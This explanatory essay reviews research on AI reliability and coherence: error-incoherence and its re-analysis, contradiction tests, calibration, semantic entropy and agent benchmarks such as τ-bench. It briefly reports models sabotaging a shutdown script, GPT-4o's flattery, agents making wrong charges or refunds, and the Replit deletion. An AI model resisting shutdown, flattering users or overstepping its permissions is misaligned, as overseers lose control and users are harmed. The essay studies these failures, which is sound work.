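A common worry in AI safety is that a very capable system will competently pursue a goal its developers never wanted. Hägele and colleagues call their results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

A system can still consistently pursue a badly chosen objective that developers trained it on. The researchers divide bias into two parts: the gap between what a model does and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people actually wanted. They believe the second gap was not meaningful in their test tasks. Where objectives are poor, they expect it to account for most of the error as models improve, because better training reduces the first gap and the variance. They therefore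 consider research on badly specified goals relatively more important. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 may be an example of such an error, since training on poorly weighted ratings would push most of its answers in the same direction.

The inference about industrial accidents is much weaker than the measurements. Most of the errors in the study are wrong exam answers and failed software repairs. A model that sometimes picks option B on a physics question isn't pursuing a goal, so the variation in its answers is little evidence of whether it would pursue one consistently.

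The LessWrong critique adds that a high share of variance can be reassuring for no good reason. In its example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, so almost all of its error is variance. The critique questions why this should convince anyone that the model won't pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that having such a model would be a much better position to be in, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time. He also argued that measured trends have often held from small models to large ones, and said he trusts them more than thought experiments.

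This reply is reasonable if errors on tests and the pursuit of goals follow the same trends, but nobody has shown that they do. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that parts of the blog post announcing the study were sloppy, and apologised. The revised version explains that the study measures the makeup of a model's errors, not how many errors it makes or how consistent its successful runs are.

### The re-analysis

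*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) challenges the measure. It examines how the measure works on the multiple-choice tests of open models, where each run produces a single letter.

The scoring uses logarithms, much like the loss in training. It gives the chosen letter a probability of almost 1 and every other letter a probability of 10<sup>−12</sup> rather than 0, which could make the loss infinite. A right answer has a loss of about 0, and a wrong one a loss of $L = -\ln(10^{-12})$, or about 27.6. Let $p_g$ be the share of runs that give the right answer and $p_m$ the share that give the model's most common answer, right or wrong.

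1. The average error is about $(1-p_g)L$, because a share $1-p_g$ of the runs each lose $L$.
2. To find the bias, the software needs an average answer, which it gets by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. An option chosen in a share $p$ of runs has an average logarithm of about $-(1-p)L$. The software then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. This raises the most common answer's logarithm to about 0 and every other option's by the same amount, $(1-p_m)L$. The right answer ends up at $-(p_m-p_g)L$, so the bias term is $(p_m-p_g)L$.
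3. The variance is the rest of the error, $(1-p_g)L-(p_m-p_g)L$, or $(1-p_m)L$.

Dividing the variance by the error gives

$$\text{Error-incoherence} \approx \frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g}$$

Whenever the most common answer is right, $p_m$ and $p_g$ are equal and the question scores 1, regardless of how often the model gets it wrong. Graham and colleagues illustrate this with invented answers to a three-option question. A model that gives the right answer in eight runs out of nine scores 1.000. A model that gives the same wrong answer in eight runs out of nine, and the right one in the ninth, scores (1/9)/(8/9), or 0.125. The two models are equally consistent, since each gives its usual answer in all but one run.

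Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original study's data. Three of them don't depend on which answer is right. Answer entropy measures how spread out a model's final answers are, in the same way as the token entropy described earlier. Self-disagreement is how often two runs give different answers, and the flip rate is how often a run departs from the most common answer. The fourth measure, the lapse rate, is how often a model gets wrong a question that it usually gets right. These measures give the following results for the invented examples.

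| Measure | Right in 8 of 9 runs | Same wrong answer in 8 of 9 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error-incoherence | 1.000 | 0.125 |
| Answer entropy | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Self-disagreement | 22% | 22% |
| Flip rate | 11% | 11% |
| Lapse rate | 11% | Does not apply |

On the real data, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. This was true on the hardest fifth of MMLU and on both the whole of GPQA and its hardest fifth. On the same MMLU questions, however, error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest.

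The measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions ten times. The smaller model gives the same wrong answer every time to 50 of the questions and gets each of the others right in eight runs. The larger model gives the same wrong answer every time to ten of the questions and gets each of the other 90 right in nine runs.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
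| Wrong answers in 1,000 runs | 600 | 190 |
| Runs that depart from the usual answer | 100 | 90 |
| Error-incoherence | 17% | 47% |

The larger model departs from its usual answers less often, but its error-incoherence is almost three times as high because it makes far fewer consistent mistakes. The pass-or-fail formula can have the same effect, so logarithmic scoring isn't the only reason for it. Under that formula, a test that a program passes in nine out of ten runs has an error-incoherence of 0.9, while one that it passes in one out of ten has an error-incoherence of 0.1, although the runs vary equally.

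Hägele and colleagues could answer that this is what they meant to measure. Nearly half of the larger model's mistakes are lapses on questions it usually gets right, compared with a sixth of the small model's. The other four measures also have a weakness for that purpose, since a model that is right more often will tend to vary less in its answers, whatever its remaining mistakes look like. Hägele and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the re-analysis, although Sohl-Dickstein's answer to the earlier critique addresses some of the same points.

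I think the re-analysis refutes the claim that larger models are less coherent, in the ordinary sense of contradicting themselves more. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that variance can make up a larger share of a larger model's errors on hard questions, or affect the $1/E$ result.

The finding about longer reasoning also still holds for now. Graham and colleagues compared models of different sizes, not runs of different lengths. Their objection also doesn't seem to explain the finding. Error-incoherence tends to rise with accuracy, but models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer, so this effect alone should have lowered their error-incoherence on those questions. Applying the four other measures to long and short runs would be a useful next test.

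Research on other kinds of consistency doesn't show a simple relationship with model size either. In *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in pictures, larger models made fewer mistakes, but the share of mistakes that matched one predictable wrong count rose from 51% to 63%. This compares mistakes across different pictures, not repeated runs, but it suggests that a more accurate model's remaining errors can become more systematic. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested whether models' preferences keep a sensible order as the options change, and found no steady trend with size among versions of GPT-5.4. The smallest version with reasoning turned on passed the strictest check 58.2% of the time, compared with 41.3% for the standard version without reasoning.

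### Ambiguity and indifference

Graham and colleagues identify two causes of varied answers other than error or confusion: ambiguity, when a question has several reasonable readings, and indifference, when the system has no preference between the options.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave reasoning models a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the resistance largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The original prompt was ambiguous, and the models may simply have interpreted its two conflicting instructions differently from run to run.

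Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between saving the lives of people from one country and people from another. An indifferent model still has to name a country, so something as trivial as an association with the country's name could decide its choice. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

The same doubt applies to some of Hägele and colleagues' safety questions. In one example, which they chose because its variance was among the highest, Claude Sonnet 4 switches between two answers in almost every run when asked about being disconnected. The question offered only two options, with none for "unclear" or "no preference." This objection applies less to the exam questions because each has one right answer.

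### A test for contradictions

Graham and colleagues wrote a test designed to exclude both causes. Its 175 questions are short and clear, and have either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. One comes from someone who has had four beers in two hours, feels fine and wants to drive home. Others are about which tools the model has or whether it has goals its developers didn't intend. Models can answer in any form, so a model that finds a question unclear can say so every time without contradicting itself.

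The researchers ran each question 20 times. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read all 20 answers together and sorted them into groups. Answers belong in different groups only if nobody could sincerely hold both positions, so differences in wording don't count. The score is the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If all 20 answers are compatible, the score is 0. One incompatible answer gives about 0.20, an even split between two positions gives 0.69, and 20 mutually incompatible answers give the maximum of 3.0. Some methods for predicting when a model is wrong are also based on grouping answers by meaning before calculating entropy.

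The 16 commercial models in the study, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, scored 0.06 on average. A model would get this score if it gave one incompatible answer in 20 on three questions out of ten and none on the rest. The share of questions on which all 20 answers were compatible ranged from 71% to 94% across the models.

The test can detect contradictions. Graham and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-4.1 further trained on narrow and often harmful material. A version trained to write insecure code scored 0.89 and gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers to a question about who it was. This version also lost 16 percentage points on a school mathematics test, so some of its contradictions may reflect lost ability. Other versions had no such loss but still contradicted themselves more than the commercial models did.

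In a smaller test, the researchers asked 20 factual questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. Every commercial model gave 60 compatible answers to each of at least 17 questions. The answers were more stable than the earlier results on wording might suggest, but the questions concerned familiar subjects, such as whether lightning can strike the same place twice. The judge also ignored differences that a strict grader might have marked as errors.

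The judge seems reliable enough for these comparisons. When it reread the answers in a different order, its verdicts on whether they contained a contradiction matched its original ones 92% of the time. Verdicts from a much smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the judge's equally often. On 87 artificial sets of answers with known groupings, the judge made no mistakes. But both judges come from Anthropic, as do six of the 16 commercial models, so it would be useful to add a judge that Anthropic didn't train.

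Graham and colleagues deliberately made the test conservative, so a high score is good evidence of a problem, but a low score doesn't show that a model is consistent. Twenty runs can easily miss a position a model takes only rarely. The researchers also chose questions they thought had clear answers, and many of these concern subjects on which developers train their models to respond in a particular way. The researchers acknowledge that this could favour the commercial models.

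The test also doesn't measure whether answers are correct. A model that told the driver in all 20 runs that four beers were fine would get a perfect score of 0. Because the test uses single questions without tools, it doesn't cover the long tasks on which Hägele and colleagues found the highest error-incoherence.

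## Whether failure can be foreseen

Knowing a model's accuracy isn't enough to foresee which of its answers will be wrong. Suppose an accounting firm is choosing between two programs that read invoices, and each misreads 100 out of 1,000. Program A's errors are all on the 100 handwritten invoices, so a clerk can check those and trust the rest. Program B's errors could be on any invoice, so the clerk would have to check all 1,000.

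A warning of failure can come from the system, if it gives a useful confidence level with each answer, or from the user, who may know which tasks tend to go wrong.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure calibration error, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

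$$\text{Calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total.

Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It's the same measure, AUROC, that researchers used for the sepsis model, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

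The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and result:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The confidence $p_i$ runs from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

Suppose three chatbots give the same ten answers, six of them right, but attach different levels of confidence.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
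|---|---|---|---|
| Four right answers | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| One wrong answer | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Two right answers | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Three wrong answers | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| **Calibration error** | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| **Discrimination** | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| **Brier score** | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Chatbot A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, its average success rate, so its confidence can't help a user find the four mistakes. Chatbot C is badly overconfident, but a user who learned that its answers at 90% confidence are wrong could find every mistake. The Brier score depends on accuracy, calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the score alone doesn't show which of the three is poor.

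Like the penalties for wrong guesses discussed earlier, the Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest reporting of confidence. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.21 if it states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that research has paid too much attention to calibration and too little to discrimination. In studies of factual questions, they found that discrimination mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and discrimination of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, it would answer about 38, 36 of them correctly, and withhold another 39 right answers. With discrimination of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and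 it became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

The exact losses depend on how the simulation spreads confidence across answers. Gemini 4 Carbon rarely guessed on the AA-Omniscience questions, and its results suggest that a real model can do fairly well, although they don't show how many right answers it withheld.

### Token probabilities and stated percentages

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to use the probability it gave to the tokens in its answer. This takes little extra computation, because the model calculates the probability anyway, but it mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 50%, "It's Paris" 30% and "The capital is Paris" 20%. All three mean the same thing, so the probability of that answer is 100%, but no single wording gets more than 50%. Companies also restrict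 access to the probabilities.

Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, did this with 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

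To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The models also stated the probability that the guess was within one, five, ten or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables gave the correct probabilities. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their chance of being right was 9.6%.

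Reasoning models did much better on this task. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of being right was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models. For every ten percentage points of added difficulty, overconfidence rose by about 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 points in the others. The smaller rise matters because a warning is most useful on hard questions, where mistakes are common.

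Small models' stated confidence may contain almost no information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones considerably better.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

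The researchers emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini, wasn't the best calibrated. This is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration differ, because Gemini's Brier score matched Claude's to three decimal places. The result for their one human volunteer is more persuasive. With internet access and a minute per question, the volunteer got 70.5% right, against Gemini's 82.7%, but had a Brier score of 0.105. If each had always given their own average accuracy as their confidence, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer was evidently much better at telling which answers were doubtful, though one person can't represent people in general.

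### Agreement among samples

A third source of confidence is whether the model gives the same answer when asked again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures this consistency while ignoring differences in wording.

1. The model answers the question once at a low temperature. This is the answer to be judged.
2. It answers ten more times at temperature 1.
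3. A language model compares the ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together when the question asks for France's capital.
4. The software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, or simply counts the answers, and calculates the entropy of the groups. The formula is the one in the later test for contradictions.

High semantic entropy means the model's answers differ in meaning, so the original answer is probably unreliable. These invented examples use the counting version.

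| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All mean Paris, in various wordings | 0 |
| Eight mean Paris and two mean Lyon | 0.50 |
| Ten different birthdays | 2.30 |
| The same wrong birthday ten times | 0 |

Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average discrimination was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that treated every wording as a different answer. Asking the model whether its answer was true, and reading the probability it assigned to "True", gave 0.70. The tests used small and medium-sized models from 2023, such as Llama 2.

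Grouping answers by meaning requires judgement. When asked for the launch date of a television service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in different groups because the year doesn't imply the day, so it flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

The last row of the table describes a more serious problem. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured how often this happens with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on general knowledge questions. For about 12% of the model's hallucinations, all ten answers were identical.

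The problem may be larger in other settings. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models on seven sets of questions for a bank. Depending on the set, for between 39% and 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers, all the answers fell into one group, which makes semantic entropy zero. The table gives discrimination for GPT-5.4 on five of the sets.

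| Questions | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |

Semantic entropy was no better than chance on four of these sets, but this doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 repeated the same mistakes. Unlike Farquhar and colleagues, Pawar and colleagues used software that turned each answer into a list of numbers and grouped answers with similar lists, so two summaries that differed in one figure could end up in the same group. The graded measure uses the same lists without sorting answers into groups. It detected differences in the summaries and cheques that the grouping had hidden, but found little difference in the finance and reading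 questions, so the wrong answers there probably had much the same meaning each time.

Token probabilities can help when a model's sampled answers agree, because low probabilities may signal a mistake even in an answer the model repeats. But they miss many mistakes. Among questions whose sampled answers formed a single group, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinations, depending on the question set, had lower token uncertainty than a typical correct answer. Pawar and colleagues also trained programs to combine token probabilities with agreement between samples. These programs gave the best result in nearly half of the comparisons, but they need examples already marked as right or wrong. Each set had at most 200 questions, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

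Another possible check is to ask a different company's model, but models can make the same mistakes. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Their agreement would have reassured a doctor that a wrong answer was right.

### What users expect

People usually decide whether to trust a chatbot without any of these scores. They might naturally assume that a system that can do something hard can also do something easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, up to GPT-4, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*.

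The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered geography and science questions, and reformatted information. The researchers used people's expectations to rate the difficulty of the tasks from 0 to 100, and marked each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant (not answering the question). Larger models and models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers. They also avoided fewer questions, but gave wrong answers to many of those that other models had avoided.

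On average, models did worse on tasks that people thought were harder, but there was rarely a range of difficulty in which users could safely stop checking the answers. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on tasks of medium and high difficulty, and still made mistakes on some of the easiest. A model might add two 50-digit numbers correctly and then fail at "Add 3913 and 92".

Checking the output didn't make up for this, because people who were shown the models' responses often accepted wrong ones as correct. This error was rare only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to verify.

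The study's results are less negative than its title suggests. The newer models were more accurate and less sensitive to wording. Much of the older models' avoidance consisted of text that didn't answer the question, rather than an honest "I don't know", so little was lost when it declined. The trend towards answering everything was also not permanent, as the low hallucination rates of some 2026 models show.

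Teaching people where a model fails seems to help them anticipate its errors. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, sorted the questions in two datasets by type and found sizeable groups that a model often got wrong. In a user study, teaching people these patterns made them better at anticipating mistakes, but it didn't improve the accuracy of the person and model working together. One possible reason is that people can expect a wrong answer without knowing the right one.

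### Whether stated doubt helps

Yona and colleagues suggest that models should express doubt instead of choosing between a confident answer and none. An answer such as "I think it was 1998, but I'm not sure" still gives the user the information, along with a warning. They want the wording to reflect whether the model would give the same answer again. This is easier than determining whether the answer is true, but it has the same weakness as semantic entropy, since a mistake the model always repeats would be worded confidently. They also propose calling only confident errors hallucinations. Under that definition, adding a suitable warning to a false answer reduces the hallucination rate, but the warning helps only users who act on it.

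Some evidence suggests that people respond to how a model words its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's token-based confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

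These were older models, and most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had to rely on the wording. Chatbot users are often in the same position, though, and researchers have since found other ways wording misleads them. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that fluent language and citations can hide factual mistakes from people evaluating answers.

Words such as "probably" are imprecise. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. An accurate percentage avoids this problem. Stating uncertainty may not always reduce trust. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study in which a medium level of stated uncertainty increased it.

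If a chatbot gives a long answer, such as a two-page travel plan, and marks nine statements as doubtful, the user still has to work out which ones could spoil the trip. *U-Lens* (2026) argues that software should help people find the uncertain parts, judge how much they matter and decide what to do about them.

### Predictability as a design goal

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that developers should prioritize predictability over performance. The proposal concerns whether people can anticipate success or safety, not the exact output. Someone who asks for an original speech doesn't want to foresee every sentence, but does want to know that it won't be offensive.

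The paper illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars that each succeed 62.5% of the time on average. One does worse as roads become more winding, and another as fog gets thicker, so passengers could easily decide when not to use them. The performance of two others depends on both conditions, and the failures of the last two follow no simple pattern.

Unpredictability, on this account, is the lowest average error that any permitted forecaster can achieve. With the Brier score as the measure of error, this is

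$$Q = \min_{\hat{p}\in F}\ \text{average of } (\hat{p}-v)^2$$

Here $F$ is the set of permitted forecasters, $\hat{p}$ is a forecaster's estimate of the chance of success, and $v$ is 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. The result depends on who is forecasting. If a car fails only on winding roads in fog, its failures are harder to predict for someone who can see only the map than for someone who can also see the weather.

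Separate software can also forecast failures. In one of the paper's experiments, researchers trained a small program to predict whether GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, would succeed at tasks such as reformatting data. Rejecting tasks with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. The success rate rose from 55.2% on all tasks to 69.2% on those that remained. GPT-3's own confidence gave slightly better forecasts, but calculating it required running GPT-3, whereas the small program could reject a task before anyone paid for an answer.

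Under the paper's definition, a system that always succeeds is perfectly predictable, which partly supports the objection that sufficient accuracy makes predicting failure unnecessary. But a system that always fails is also perfectly predictable. The paper therefore recommends balancing predictability against performance in practice, although it gives predictability priority in principle.

For systems that are very good but imperfect, the answer depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose the accounting firm is offered program C, which makes only ten errors in 1,000 invoices but makes them unpredictably. Checking an invoice costs £1, and the clerk always finds the error. Program A costs £100 in checks and leaves no mistakes. Program C, if nobody checks its work, costs nothing in checks but leaves ten mistakes. Program C is cheaper only if each unnoticed mistake costs less than £10. If it made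 only one error in 1,000, that threshold would rise to £100.

Greater accuracy therefore reduces the value of foresight, and current models may already be accurate enough for choosing a film or drafting a birthday message. Payments or medical doses would require far greater accuracy. Program A's advantage also lasts only while handwriting reliably predicts its errors. If a new supplier sends printed invoices in a typeface that program A misreads, the clerk will have no reason to check them.

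## Whether a system succeeds every time

Before a firm lets an agent pay invoices without a clerk, it needs to know whether the agent will get the same kind of invoice right every time. Average accuracy doesn't show this. Suppose two agents, both with an expected accuracy of 80%, attempt ten tasks five times each. Agent A always completes eight of the tasks and never completes the other two. Agent B has an 80% chance of completing each task on each run.

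| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five runs (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five runs (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |

For agent B, the chance that all five runs succeed is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 0.33, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 0.9997. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does, both averaged over the tasks.

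Agent B is the better choice if software can check the results. A developer who has automatic tests for a program can run agent B five times and keep a version that passes. Researchers first used pass@k for this kind of programming task. But an airline passenger who asks for a refund gets only one run, and the airline wants the next four passengers with the same request to get the right answer too.

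### Estimating pass^k

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k to test customer-service agents. If an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad \text{pass}^k = \text{average of } \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from $n$. Five runs contain ten pairs. If four runs succeed, six of those pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed success rate of 80% would give 64%. Squaring gives too high an estimate on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the square by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

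The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but if only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more money. The agent succeeds if its messages contain the right amounts and the shop's database ends in the one correct state. An agent still passes if it makes the correct change without asking the customer to confirm it, so the test is lenient in that respect.

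In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had a 61% chance of success on every task, like agent B, and 61% if it had always succeeded on the same 61% of tasks, like agent A. GPT-4o was evidently reliable on some tasks and erratic on others. The model is now old, but researchers still use pass^k. *T1-Bench* (2026), a newer test of agents, reports it alongside pass@k.

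### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeated success is only part of what an engineer would call reliability. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other safety-critical systems, and found four recurring concerns, which they turned into 12 measures for agents.

| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same types of action, take them in the same order, and use similar resources |
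| Robustness | How much of the agent's accuracy remains after tool faults, changes in data formats, or rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score of the agent's stated confidence |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

Outcome consistency is

$$\text{average of } (2p-1)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed on a task, and the average is over all the tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. Agent A therefore scores 1. Agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.36, if there are enough runs to measure its success rate accurately. With five runs per task, its score would average about 0.49, because by luck some tasks would look more consistent than they are.

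The formula corrects a mistake in an earlier version of the study. According to the researchers' results page, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the old formula gave 0 to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. Four successes in five runs therefore scored the same as three, whereas the new formula gives 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. Consistency scores from the earlier version aren't comparable with the current ones.

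The researchers tested 15 models, from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so much of the remaining variation for those models came from the servers' arithmetic. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each request, with typos and abbreviations such as "pls". In separate runs, they injected faults into 20% of tool calls and changed details such as date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

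### Small gains in two years

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved greatly over 24 months but reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The comparison between accuracy and reliability depends partly on their scales. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that fails five tasks out of six already gets 0.69, so the reliability score has little room to rise.

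But part of the improvement in reliability is an improvement in accuracy. The overall score measures predictability with the Brier score, reversed so that higher is better. An agent that always states 90% confidence would score 0.32 if it were right 16.7% of the time and 0.83 if it were right 80% of the time, even though its stated confidence would be no more useful for predicting when it will fail. The conclusion that reliability should be measured separately is sound, but the size of the difference between the two trends is hard to interpret.

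Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy.

| Accuracy | Number of agents | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 1 | 0.80 |
| 27.6% to 71.1% | 10 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| 74.6% to 80.0% | 4 | 0.81 to 0.87 |

The least accurate agent is among the most consistent because it fails so regularly. This may help explain the finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Both explanations could be right. As with error-incoherence, a consistency score that ignores how often a model succeeds can make a weak model look good.

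Across runs, agents were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them. Their use of computing resources also varied considerably, especially on GAIA, which makes it hard for a business to budget for them.

### Rewording, faults and confidence

Rewording a request reduced agents' accuracy more than technical faults did. On Princeton University's tracker, eight of the 15 agents kept essentially all their accuracy when tools failed, but none did when requests were reworded. The losses from rewording were small for most leading models on τ-bench and much larger for several models on GAIA. An airline agent in τ-bench has only a few possible actions, so it often takes the same one even if it reads a request slightly differently. On the open web, which agents search in GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead to a different search.

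The fault test may have been too easy, though. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so if the experiment followed this code, a fault reached the agent in about 2% of calls, not 20%. The researchers acknowledge that their changes covered only a small part of what agents meet in real use.

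Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent on the tracker had a discrimination score of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. A firm using it could estimate how many tasks would fail but would learn almost nothing about which ones to check.

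Even the improvement on τ-bench has had little practical effect so far. For most models, accepting only the tasks on which they stated the highest confidence was no better than choosing tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

### Why severity stays out of the average

The safety score is 1 minus the product of two numbers: the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of its violations. One agent on the tracker broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53 on a scale where 1 is the worst, so its safety score is 0.97. Including this score in the overall average would have raised the agent's reliability from 0.86 to 0.89, despite these violations.

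Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of the average and treat any decline in safety as a separate reason for concern. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

The researchers also say that measures like theirs could have given warning of the Replit deletion and similar incidents. That is plausible, but they didn't test the products involved, and it's much easier to choose the right test after an accident.

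### Limits and two objections

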